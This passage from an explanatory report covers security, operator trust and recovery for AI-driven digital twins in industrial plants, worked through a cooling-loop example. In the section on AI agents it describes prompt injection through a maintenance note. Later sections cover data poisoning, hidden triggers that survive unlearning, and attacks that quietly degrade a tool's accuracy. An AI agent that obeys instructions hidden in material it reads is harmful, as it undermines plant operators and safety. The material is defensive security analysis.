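An owner can protect the equipment from a compromised twin by letting data flow only out of the plant. Plant systems send readings to the twin, which has no connection for sending anything back. A *data diode* enforces this in hardware, so unlike a firewall, it does not depend on rules that someone could misconfigure. CISA and its partners recommend "push-based" designs of this general kind, in which AI systems receive data from the plant without permanent access to its network.

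| | One-way export | Two-way link |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder inside the twin | cannot reach the pump through this link | can send any command that the controller accepts |
| False reading from the plant | still reaches the twin | still reaches the twin |
| New pump setting | an operator enters it by hand | the twin can send it |
| Type in Kritzinger's typology | digital shadow | digital twin, if both directions are automatic |

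The cost is that the twin cannot control anything. Voas and colleagues state that command and control requires links in both directions.

A diode protects the equipment but not the twin or the people who rely on it. As with any digital shadow, an operator may still act manually on a wrong forecast. New software and models also have to enter the plant, and Voas and colleagues note that even very secure networks receive updates on USB drives. Each delivery is a brief inbound link, so someone has to check the files and their signatures before using them.

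For the cooling loop, one-way export is the better choice if the twin suggests a new setting only a few times a day, since each change takes the operator perhaps a minute. A two-way link makes sense only when the twin must respond faster than a person can, and the controller should still limit which settings it accepts from the twin. For example, if the controller rejected any flow target below 3.6, an intruder with full control of the twin could waste energy but could not set off the 50 °C alarm by lowering the target, because the outlet reaches 47.8 °C at a flow of 3.6.

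That protection works only if the flow meter is accurate and the heat load stays the same. If the meter read 20 percent high, a recorded flow of 3.6 would really be 3, and the intruder could bring the water to 53.3 °C without breaking the limit.

### Zero trust and old equipment

Zero trust assumes that every device can prove its identity, but many devices in industrial plants cannot. CISA and its co-authors write that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, and that applying office-style zero trust everywhere in a plant is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Equipment may stay in service for decades, and even a routine security scan can knock an old device offline. If the pump's controller is one of these devices, it may accept a correctly formatted command from any machine that can reach it, so an intruder on that part of the network would not need to steal an account.

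The usual remedy is to check identity before a connection reaches the device. Remote users can be made to enter only through a *jump host*, a well-protected computer where they must prove their identity. A gateway can do the same check for messages between machines. Neither can stop someone who plugs a laptop into the network behind it, so access control also includes locks on doors and cabinets.

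Newer industrial equipment often supports secure communication, but owners commonly leave it off to keep older devices working. Where owners can turn it on, CISA and its co-authors generally prioritize signing messages over encrypting them. One reason is that when a security certificate expires, a controller may be unable to read encrypted commands but can still read signed commands sent unencrypted, so the plant keeps running. However, until someone renews the certificate, the controller is acting on messages whose source it cannot properly verify.

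The same conflict arises with people. An operator who cannot log in while the water approaches 50 °C may do more harm than an intruder would. CISA and its co-authors therefore call emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggest special accounts that work for a limited time and leave a detailed record. Because these accounts are also attractive targets, they should give access to the pump controls but not to the training data or the model store. Nobody needs to retrain a model during an emergency.

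For less urgent work, the plant can grant write access to individual data points in a controller and require a second proof of identity before anyone changes the controller's program. In many plants, that second proof is physical presence, which a remote attacker cannot provide.

### Suppliers with remote access

Pump makers, software companies and maintenance contractors may all need access to a twin or the equipment behind it. CISA and its co-authors report that intruders have corrupted suppliers' software updates and exploited the unrestricted remote access that some plants give to suppliers. They do not say how common either is, so an owner cannot tell from their account which route to close first.

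Plants can limit a supplier's account to an agreed maintenance window, route its connections through a jump host and record the session. If the supplier needs two hours a month, the account is closed more than 99 percent of the time. An intruder could still wait for the window, and recording may not prevent damage because network monitors typically detect nothing wrong until the intruder starts sending malicious commands.

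The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners says owners should know where their training data is and whether a supplier uses it from a cloud service or from another country, whose government may have legal power over the supplier. It also warns that a model can retain information from its training data. Deleting a month of flow readings from the historian does not remove what a supplier's model has already learned from them.

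The guidance recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products, list the software components and explain where the models run. Suppliers should also tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. Owners should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and they should be able to switch off its AI features themselves. CISA and its partners advise treating an AI system like any other new plant equipment when integrating it. Engineers should test it away from the live plant first, and any remote connection should go through access points the plant already controls.

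This advice is voluntary, and much of it concerns disclosure. A complete list of components would help an owner find out whether a known flaw affects the twin, but it would not show that someone had stolen the supplier's password.

### Insiders with valid rights

The engineer in the earlier example has permission to clean the training set and quietly deletes its hottest readings, so a stricter login would not prevent this. It helps to limit how much one person can do alone, as the Clark–Wilson model does, and to make the log detailed enough for a colleague to notice that every deleted reading was above 45 °C.

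Shared accounts weaken the second of these protections. CISA's zero trust guide notes that operators in some plants share a privileged account, often because the equipment supports only one. If six operators use the same login, the lineage record can't show which of them made a bad change. A *credential vault*, which stores the password and can change it regularly, makes it easier to cut off people who leave. If the vault requires each operator to log in individually before releasing the password, its log can also show who had the account at the time.

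Intruders can look like authorized users. In a technique called *living off the land*, they use the plant's own programming tools and commands instead of bringing in malware. A pump command from a stolen operator account may look exactly like one from the operator. Detection then depends on context, such as a command at an unusual hour or an unscheduled retraining run, but a patient intruder can avoid both.

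### AI agents that can change a twin

An AI agent can use software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. An agent that maintains a twin might clean data, retrain the model and adjust settings, which would give it access to several of the eight write paths. Rose and colleagues apply the same access rules to programs as to people, so the agent needs its own account and only the rights its task requires. CISA and its partners add that logs should identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell whether an engineer changed a constant or an agent did so through the engineer's account.

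An agent with valid rights poses some of the same problems as an insider, and an outsider may be able to influence it without stealing an account. CISA and its partners list *prompt injection* among the risks of AI systems. The attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads while working. For example, a maintenance note might include an instruction to discard the latest calibration. The agent has permission to change the training data, even if the person who wrote the note does not.

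It is therefore safer to assume that the agent will sometimes make a harmful request and to restrict what the request can achieve. In the retraining procedure above, an agent could take the place of the data engineer or the model engineer, but it should not also run the test, release the model or edit the list of permissions. Giving those jobs to a second agent would provide less protection than it appears to if both agents use the same underlying AI model, because the same misleading note might fool both.

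Speed is another reason for limits. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An agent could change the pump setting three times a second, where an engineer might make that many changes in a shift. A controller that accepts only one small change to its target every ten minutes would give the operator a chance to see the first bad setting before the next one arrives.

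## How corrupted twins affect operators' decisions and trust

Whether an operator stops a bad pump setting depends partly on how much they trust the twin. Both too much trust and too little have caused problems with older kinds of automation, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

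### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the person then does, such as slowing the pump because the twin recommends it. Trustworthiness is a property of the twin that depends on how well it works, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Voas and colleagues use "trust" to mean a probability, which is closer to trustworthiness.

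How much operators rely on a digital twin depends on the time they have as well as on their trust in it. They may follow advice they distrust because checking it would take too long, or have no time to consult a twin they trust.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do, an idea Lee and See credit to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994). Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it can lead to misuse, where people rely on the system when they should not. Distrust is trust that falls short of those capabilities, and it can lead to disuse, where people reject a system that would have helped them. The 2025 review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* applies the same scheme to digital twins.

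An operator's trust should also vary with the situation. After engineers installed the hotter machinery, the cooling loop's twin's forecast was still within its 2 °C tolerance at a flow of 10 but about 5 °C too low at a flow of 4. An operator with well-calibrated trust would accept the first forecast and check the second. Lee and See would say that an operator who trusted both equally had poor *resolution*, because the operator's trust changed little when the twin's capability changed a lot.

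Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they need a record of decisions to measure reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining AI output to drone operators and records each operator's decision before and after using the interface. It then measures how often operators rightly switch to the AI's answer and how often they rightly keep their own.

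Suppose an operator disagrees with the cooling loop's twin 30 times. The twin is right in 20 of these cases, and the operator switches to its answer in 18 of them. The operator is right in the other 10 but still switches in 7, and so keeps a correct judgement only 30 percent of the time. Switching in 25 of the 30 cases still looks sensible while the twin is usually right. Corrupted data would make it more common for the twin to be wrong when the operator is right.

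### False alarms, missed alarms and false displays

Corrupted data can make a twin raise a false alarm, miss a real fault or show a convincing but false picture of the plant. In the cooling loop, these could look as follows:

| | Real outlet temperature | What the operator sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 40 °C | the twin warns of 52 °C | stopping the machinery for nothing |
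| Missed alarm | 51.25 °C | the twin gives no warning, but a separate gauge shows 51.25 °C | not looking at the gauge |
| False display | 51.25 °C | every screen shows 40 °C | treating the plant as normal |

An operator who checks a false alarm will discover the error, but people will find a missed alarm only if they look at another instrument. A convincing false display, like the replayed readings in the Stuxnet attack, gives them no reason to do so.

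The thesis *Human detection of attacks against cyber-physical systems* found that people often notice the effects of an attack as anomalies but blame a technical failure. Operators who made this mistake might replace a working thermometer and leave the intruder in the network.

### Experiments with false instruments

The most detailed evidence comes from pilots. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) had 22 pilots fly approaches to Munich by hand in a simulator. For one group, the needle that points to a radio beacon swung round as if the aircraft had passed over the beacon, when it was still eight nautical miles away. The correct turning point was 3.8 miles before the beacon, so a pilot who believed the needle would turn too early.

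Each pilot flew two test approaches, one with a warning from air traffic control about a possible cyberattack and one without. One group had a working beacon, so for them the warning was a false alarm.

| | Average workload, out of 100 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Working beacon, no warning | 24 | 0 of 11 |
| Working beacon, false warning | 37 | 3 of 11 |
| False beacon, correct warning | 42 | 3 of 10 |
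| False beacon, no warning | 49 | 6 of 10 |

Pilots with the false beacon made the wrong decision 3.3 times as often as the others. Overall, pilots made six wrong decisions with a warning and six without. The results suggest that correct warnings helped and false ones did harm, but the difference within each group was too small to rule out chance. The false warning also took pilots' attention away from flying, reducing the share of viewing time they spent on basic instruments, such as speed and altitude, from 60 to 39 percent.

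Gontar and colleagues designed the task so that about half the pilots would fail, so these figures do not show how often real crews would fail. Their statistical test of decisions also counts each pilot's two flights as separate cases, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The groups also differed in experience. Pilots in the group with the false beacon averaged 6,063 flying hours, compared with 951 in the other group, so inexperience doesn't explain the first group's mistakes.

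The experiment involved no AI or digital twin. A plant operator often has more time than a pilot on approach. The operator can also usually ask someone for help, while the simulated air traffic controller refused further radio contact. The finding most likely to apply to plant operators is that a vague warning without a procedure for responding takes up attention even when nothing is wrong.

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) gave two nuclear operators six simulated leaks of reactor coolant. In four of the leaks, the instruments falsely showed normal conditions. The reactor core had enough cooling every time. The operators reported no significant increase in workload, noticed that some indicators did not match their control actions, and joked after one run that it could be a cyberattack.

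That result is encouraging but is weak evidence of how well people detect false displays. Automatic safety systems also acted during the runs, so the operators were not the core's only protection. The operators explained that their job is to follow written procedures and that they usually leave diagnosis until the plant is stable. This habit could protect a plant whose displays are wrong, as long as the false readings don't lead the operators to the wrong procedure. The test also had only one crew, and its false displays contained clues that a more careful attacker would have removed.

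### Does corrupted data destroy trust?

Research on digital twins often treats security and trust as closely linked. Alhazmi, Azzedin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Futures*, call them "interdependent properties" on which the wide adoption of twins depends. Compromised data can reduce operators' trust only if they notice the corruption. Otherwise, they trust the twin as much as before, even though that trust is no longer justified.

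With the faulty flow meter, for example, an attentive operator could have seen in March that the twin's forecasts were too high. By July, the errors in the meter and the retrained model cancelled out, so the operator's confidence might have returned just as the twin's constant reached its worst value. When the forecasts went wrong in August, after the repair, the operator might have blamed the technician.

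Trust falls when people see something go wrong. In the flights without a warning, Gontar and colleagues found an average trust rating of 3.95 out of 7 with the false beacon and 5.49 with the working one. Across all the flights, the false beacon had a large effect on trust (a partial eta squared of 0.325, where anything above 0.14 usually counts as large). A single false warning made no clear difference to trust.

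How obvious a failure is affects how people respond. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had 38 people ride in a simulated automated car while doing another task. In one failure, the turn signals silently disappeared from the car's displays, and in the other, a ransomware attack appeared on the screen. Trust fell after the failures, but people took control of the car more often after the ransomware. They steered worse than the automation, so a visible attack can provoke a risky intervention. Untrained drivers may react differently from plant operators, who have procedures for taking over.

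Distrust can outlast the fault that caused it. Gontar and colleagues did not test whether pilots' trust recovered once the beacon worked again, but recovery could be slow. An operator who relies on experience alone needs about 300 correct forecasts in a row to be 95 percent confident that a repaired twin is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. With one forecast an hour, that takes twelve and a half days, during which the operator may reject good advice, an error known as disuse. Engineers could shorten the wait by testing the repaired twin against a calibrated meter at several flows and showing operators the results.

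Operators' distrust may also spread to parts of the twin that were never faulty. Gontar and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results on this, so plant managers should not assume that operators will doubt only the temperature forecast.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good alarm is usually false when real faults are rare. Suppose that the cooling loop has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 hours. The twin's alarm detects 95 percent of these faults and sounds falsely in 1 percent of normal hours. The chance that a given alarm is real is

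$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 percent. If corrupted data raises the false alarm rate to 5 percent, the figure drops below 2 percent:

| Per 1,000 hours | Clean data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 1.9% |

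The corrupted twin still detects as many faults as before, but each alarm is much less likely to indicate a real fault. Checking an alarm is worthwhile if ignoring a real fault would cost more than about 12 times as much as the check when the data is clean, or about 54 times as much when it is corrupted. Damage to a supercomputer would easily cost more than 54 inspections, so the operator should still check.

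Gontar and colleagues cite research on the *cry-wolf effect*, in which false alarms make people respond late to real ones or not at all, especially when they are busy. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for weeks before doing any damage. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes a similar strategy, in which an attacker occasionally interferes with a tool to make its operator slowly doubt it. The paper argues that this is possible but does not test it on people.

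Corruption that hides faults is much harder to notice. In a plant that runs all year, the loop would have about nine faults. An alarm that detects 95 percent of them would miss roughly one every two years. If corruption cut detection to 50 percent, the alarm would miss more than four a year, but operators would not notice the change from the number of alarms alone, which would fall only from about 96 to 92.

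CISA's December 2025 guidance advises owners to compare an AI system's expected false positives with the base rate of real positives. In a hypothetical example about an industrial generator, it also requires false alarms to be rare and to give operators enough context to act on them. For half of the cooling loop's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the rate assumed here for clean data.

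### Over-reliance and lost skills

Operators have good reasons to rely on AI when it works. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Some used an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended responses. The system improved performance and reduced workload.

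Abbas and colleagues also warn of possible over-reliance and reduced situational awareness (knowledge of what the plant is doing). However, they report in their abstract that awareness increased in their scenarios, so this part of the evidence is unclear. They tested whether the AI was useful, not whether people would follow it after an attack. Still, operators get less practice at disagreeing with the system when it works well in normal operation.

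The December 2025 guidance describes three related risks:

- **Mental load.** Alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, as well as unnecessary downtime.
- **Dependence on AI.** If the AI misses safety information, operators who rely on it may miss the information too.
- **Lost manual skill.** Operators may forget how to run the equipment without the AI.

The guidance gives no measurements of these risks. To illustrate the risk of dependence, suppose the twin misses 5 percent of faults and an operator who watches separate gauges misses 20 percent, for unrelated reasons. Together they miss 1 percent. If the operator stops watching the gauges, the share of missed faults rises to 5 percent, even though the twin is no less accurate.

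Losing manual skills would matter most during an attack, because a corrupted twin would force operators to work by hand. CISA and its partners say that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training, but that depends on what those people do. An operator who approves the twin's pump settings all year gets no practice at choosing them, so the plant would have to schedule some hours of running without the twin.

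The damage also depends on how much work people hand over to the twin. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), on power-grid operators, cites earlier research that found automation errors have the most severe consequences in the most highly automated systems. This is another reason to use one-way export when the operator has time to enter each setting by hand.

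### Uncertainty, data age and explanations

The simplest change to a display is to show how old each reading is. If the cooling loop's thermometer stopped reporting, the operator would see "40 °C, 25 minutes old" instead of "40 °C". This exposes missing and late data but not a replay attack in which the intruder gives old readings new timestamps.

Showing operators how uncertain a twin's output is is harder. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, point out that AI systems routinely lack the means to calculate their uncertainty, and that later decisions are more difficult when a system cannot convey it. A twin trained on corrupted data can also show low uncertainty when its output is wrong. The readings from the faulty flow meter fitted the formula perfectly, so a twin that calculated its uncertainty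 from the quality of the fit would show almost none, and the display would strengthen misplaced trust. An attacker can also create this mismatch on purpose. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes an attack that makes a tool's recommendations less accurate without changing the performance information on display.

People may also ignore the uncertainty they are shown. *From Role to Person* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that people tend to accept AI recommendations uncritically even when they see explanations and confidence scores.

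Explanations can make this worse. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two kinds of decision support for industrial tasks, cites studies that link both more elaborate explanations and harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. The cooling loop suggests one reason. A twin with a constant of 80 could explain its prediction of 45 °C at a flow of 3.2 by showing that 80 divided by 3.2 is 25 and that the water enters at 20 °C. The arithmetic is correct, but the water would actually reach 51.25 °C. The explanation describes the model's calculation accurately but provides no evidence that the constant is right.

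CISA and its partners recommend that operators ask for explanations, but consider it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for operational technology. A more useful explanation would show when someone last checked the constant against an independent instrument. Voas and colleagues warn that too much information can confuse users about how to use a twin, so the display should put the date of that check ahead of a long account of the calculation.

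Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by hiding the twin's forecast until the operator has entered an estimate. According to *From Role to Person*, such measures can help, but only when there is a clear boundary between the AI and the person making the decision. They also take time, so they suit a planned change of pump setting better than an emergency.

The twin's advice also has to be stable and easy to understand. Larwood and colleagues analyse a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing sequences at an airport. If its recommendations are hard to understand or keep changing, one controller may learn to ignore them (disuse), while another may accept them without understanding them (misuse). This is an engineering analysis rather than an experiment, but it suggests that a plant should watch for operators who accept nearly all of the twin's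 advice as well as those who accept almost none.

### Independent instruments

A second instrument adds evidence that a better display of the same data cannot. In the alarm example, only 9 percent of the twin's alarms are real when the data is clean. Suppose a separate gauge has its own alarm with the same error rates, and its errors have nothing to do with the twin's. When both sound together, the chance of a real fault is

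$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95^2}{0.001 \times 0.95^2 + 0.999 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.90$$

or 90 percent. Even if corruption raises the twin's false alarm rate to 5 percent, the figure is still about 64 percent. If the gauge gets its data from the same compromised gateway, however, its agreement may add nothing.

The gauge should help operators decide which alarms are urgent, but they should not ignore the others. The two alarms sound together for only about 90 percent of faults, so a rule that required both would miss roughly one in ten.

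CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Adams and colleagues note that nuclear operators already use analog displays in the control room and local displays elsewhere in the plant. An operator who knows how the cooling pump sounds at different speeds might notice that it was running slowly even though the screen showed normal flow. These checks work best if operators use them regularly, because someone who reads a gauge once a year may not know what a normal reading looks like.

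### Training with faulty twins

Operators can practise with false data in a simulator. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tested a half-day course with eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers. The simulator falsified the position data that aircraft broadcast, for example by cloning aircraft, making them appear to stand still or giving them false altitudes. The controllers completed one measured run after a short briefing and another after an animated video about the attacks.

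The average score rose from −391 to −199, an improvement of about 49 percent, and seven of the eight controllers improved. But every score was still negative, because the penalties for missed and wrongly identified attacks outweighed the points for correct answers. The study shows that controllers can quickly get better at identifying attacks, but it does not show that the skill lasts. It also had no control group, so some or all of the improvement may have come from using the simulator for longer rather than from the video.

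The exercise also made attacks far more common than they are in real life. Aircraft had a 30 or 40 percent chance of being involved in one, depending on when they appeared. One controller said it is hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens. Training at such high rates could instead make people suspicious of good data. The scores would reflect this only partly, because wrong guesses lowered them but they did not measure how well the controllers managed ordinary traffic.

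Too much suspicion may hurt performance. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019) describes an experiment in which 32 air-force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle that might come under cyberattack. Higher suspicion was associated with worse performance by the officer and vehicle as a team. Suspicion may not have caused the poor performance, because a more disruptive attack could have both increased suspicion and hurt performance.

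Training should therefore include sessions in which the twin is right and sessions in which an odd reading has an innocent cause. Trainers should not announce the fault beforehand. Gontar and colleagues note that pilots often know what will happen in training, which prepares them poorly for a surprise. Operators also need to practise what to do after they notice a problem. In a session described in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (2022), trainers fed two grid operators false data from a power company's stations. Once the operators noticed the errors, they had to contact the company and find the source.

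For the cooling loop, trainers could run ten sessions, each with an accurate twin, a worn thermometer or falsified flow readings, in an order the operators do not know. They should score operators for accepting correct forecasts as well as for rejecting false ones, because an operator who rejected every forecast would catch every attack but would not help run the plant.

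## Fallback, recovery and accountability

An operator who suspects that a digital twin is unreliable has to keep the plant safe before anyone knows the cause. It may be a worn flow meter, an edited training set or a legitimate change in the plant, and finding out can take weeks. The first steps therefore have to work whatever the cause is.

### Running without the twin

The operator first cuts the twin's control link at the controller or in the network, so that its commands no longer reach the pump. The link should not be cut in the twin's own software, because an intruder there could make the screen show "disconnected" while the twin kept sending commands.

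The pump still needs a flow target. The suspect twin may have set the last one, so engineers should work out a fixed fallback in advance. For the cooling loop, a flow of 5 normally keeps the outlet at 40 °C. If the flow meter read 20 percent high and hotter machinery had also raised the constant to 120, the true flow would be about 4.2 and the water would reach 48.8 °C, still below the alarm limit. Pumping power in a simple loop rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so the fallback flow of 5 takes about twice as much power as a flow of 4, which gives managers a reason to reconnect the twin too early.

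The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger this. Their safety procedures and incident response plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and operators should practise enough that they can still run the plant by hand.

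For the cooling loop, the trigger could be that the twin's temperature differs from a separate thermometer's reading by more than 2 °C for ten minutes. Someone who tampered with that thermometer could make the plant stop using the twin whenever they wanted, but this would only waste energy.

The guidance also tells owners to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. In the earlier example of two linked twins, this list would show that the fans' twin gets its temperature from the suspect one, so the operator would know to disconnect both.

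### A separate safety shutdown

Suppose the cooling loop also has a shutdown system that cuts power to the machinery at 55 °C. This system should have its own thermometer, wiring and logic. If it used the twin's calculated temperature instead, the faulty constant of 80 could prevent a shutdown. At a true flow of 2.5, the water would be at 60 °C, but the twin would calculate 52 °C and the machinery would keep running.

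Keeping the shutdown system separate from the twin makes unchecked overheating rarer because both have to fail. If a bad twin would overheat the loop once in ten years, and a separate shutdown system fails one time in 100, overheating goes unchecked about once in 1,000 years. If the shutdown relies on the twin, one corrupted constant can both cause the overheating and block the shutdown, so unchecked overheating could happen as often as once in ten years.

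Another reason to keep AI out of this job, according to CISA and its partners, is that it may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The shutdown system also needs separate hardware, because the attackers in the FBI's 2026 advisory disabled shutdown logic inside ordinary controllers. A twin could still be allowed to request a shutdown, as long as it can never prevent one.

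### Preserving the evidence

Restoring a backup can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Before repairing anything, engineers should copy the current model, its training set, the live readings, the displayed forecasts and the access logs to storage that the twin cannot access. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, in enough detail for forensic analysis.

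A lineage log keeps faulty readings alongside their corrections. *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins* (Srivastava and Bunge, 2026) applies the same principle to decisions. If a city finds an error in the drainage map it used during a flood, it should correct its twin but keep the old map and a record of who authorized each decision and why.

### Finding when the corruption began

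Good lineage records may show directly when the corruption began. If they don't, engineers need to compare the stored data with another record, such as electricity bills for the machinery. In the case of the faulty flow meter, the heat load calculated from the stored readings drops from about 420 kilowatts to about 335 at the beginning of March while electricity use stays the same, so the corruption began then.

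Engineers can also look for the first bad copy of the model by testing old copies against an independent measurement. With 52 weekly copies, they could test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the first bad copy, and repeat. This takes at most six tests, but it works only if every copy after the first bad one is also bad. Gradual corruption has no clear starting date, so the engineers would have to look for the last copy within tolerance.

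### Why last week's copy may not help

Suppose the engineers discover the problem in the second week of September, about six months after the meter went wrong. A technician has already repaired the meter, and the twin is using version 3 of the model. The table shows what they would get from four backups. The forecast is for a true flow of 3.2, at which the water reaches 51.25 °C.

| Backup from | Constant | Forecast | Readings in the backup |
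|---|---|---|---|
| last week | 80 | 45.0 °C | faulty from March to July |
| mid-June | 91.2 | 48.5 °C | faulty since March |
| late March | 100 | 51.25 °C | faulty since the start of March |
| late February | 100 | 51.25 °C | sound |

Last week's backup has the same bad constant as the running twin, so restoring it would change nothing and might falsely reassure people that the problem was fixed. If the plant deletes backups after 90 days, it no longer has a backup without the error. Engineers should therefore keep a copy of every model version they have used, which takes little space compared with years of sensor readings.

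The late March backup has the right constant but contains a month of bad readings, so the next retraining would corrupt the model again. The same could happen after restoring the February model. If the scheduled retraining on 1 October used the historian's readings from July to September, the faulty July data would bring the constant back down to 91.2. The engineers have to suspend automatic retraining until they have dealt with the bad readings.

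An old model may also be out of date. If the plant had installed hotter machinery in June, the February constant of 100 would be too low for September. A restored version therefore needs testing before it is reconnected.

### Retraining or removing the influence of bad data

Full retraining means fitting a new model without the bad data. *Machine unlearning* adjusts the existing model instead. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the ideal result is a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted records.

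The cooling loop's formula can reach that ideal exactly. Its constant is one sum divided by another, so a program can subtract the bad records from both. If a good month contributes 100 to the top sum and 1 to the bottom one, March contributes 125 and 1.5625 because its flows are 20 percent too low. For version 2, which used data from January to March, the calculation is

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 125}{1 + 1 + 1.5625} \approx 91.2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{100 + 100}{1 + 1} = 100$$

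In a neural network, which has no such pair of sums, each record affects thousands of adjustable numbers over many training steps. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so most unlearning methods can only estimate what to undo.

Engineers also need to know which records are bad. If they identified only half of the March records, spread evenly over the range of flows, removing that half would give a constant of 94.4. At a flow of 3.2, the twin would then predict 49.5 °C, just below the alarm limit, when the water would actually exceed it. Full retraining on the remaining records would give the same wrong answer. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports the equivalent problem with hidden triggers, where unidentified poison puts the trigger back into the retrained model. The paper's unlearning method is designed for cases where only some of the poison is known. It reduced the average loss of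 accuracy caused by unlearning from 5.68 percent with an earlier method to 1.41 percent.

Unlearning can also fail when all the bad records are known. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the records to be forgotten were all poisoned. Across several kinds of attack and model, existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour that the poison had caused. Speed is the main advantage of unlearning, but *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that attackers can slow the process down with carefully chosen training data.

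This evidence comes from general machine learning, not digital twins, but it supports full retraining for most plants. The slowest forecaster in the Idaho reactor study took 20 hours to train, which is a short delay when a model may have been wrong for months. Unlearning is more tempting when a supplier trained a very large model and the plant has no access to the training data. Even then, going back to an older model or doing without one is safer than relying on a repair that nobody can check.

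Sometimes engineers can correct the bad data instead of deleting it. If a calibration test shows that the meter read 20 percent low from March to July, dividing the stored flows by 0.8 recovers five months of useful records. That would not work if an intruder had changed each reading by a different amount.

### Testing before reconnection

*A digital twin should make a risky claim* (De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues, 2026) argues that a digital twin should be a model that people can test against interventions and show to be wrong. For the cooling loop, engineers could write down the twin's forecasts for flows of 10, 5 and 4, then run the pump at each flow and measure the outlet with a calibrated thermometer that does not feed the historian. The lower flows are essential because version 3 would still pass at a flow of 10.

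CISA and its partners recommend testing AI on dedicated test equipment first, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the live plant. A repaired twin could follow the same route. After that, it could run for a while without a control link, then make suggestions that an operator enters by hand, and finally send commands again. Before it does, engineers need to fix the original cause, such as a bad meter or a stolen password. A hidden trigger could still survive all these tests.

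### Who is accountable for a wrong forecast?

Several organizations could have prevented the damage from the faulty flow meter:

| Party | What it controls | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | the meter and its technical information | did not disclose how quickly the meter loses accuracy |
| Model developer | fitting and testing | never compared the constant with an independent measurement |
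| Equipment owner | maintenance, access and the decision to use a twin | let the meter's calibration lapse |
| Operator | the pump setting | chose a flow of 3.2 because the twin predicted 45 °C |

The operator is the easiest person to blame because their name is in the log next to the bad setting. But unless they had a separate gauge and time to read it, they also had the least chance of finding the error.

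Agyei (2026) distinguishes four kinds of accountability in *Beyond the algorithm*, a paper on AI in medicine. They are legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. For example, a court might make the developer pay for the damage, while the owner's managers might change the calibration schedule. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" for a gap in how organizations assign and carry out these responsibilities, which can exist even where laws apply. CISA and its partners advise owners to settle everyone's role before an incident, partly to avoid confusion over liability afterward.

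People disagree about who should carry most of the responsibility. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, and that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. The committee was mainly concerned with matters such as discrimination and privacy, where the user of a system often can't see how it works. In a plant, the same principle makes responsibility depend on the fault. The owner is best placed to catch a worn meter, while the developer is mostly responsible for a poisoned model from a supplier.

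European law leaves some questions of liability open. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it. A plant owner with damaged machinery would therefore depend mainly on its contracts.

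### The University of Bath brief

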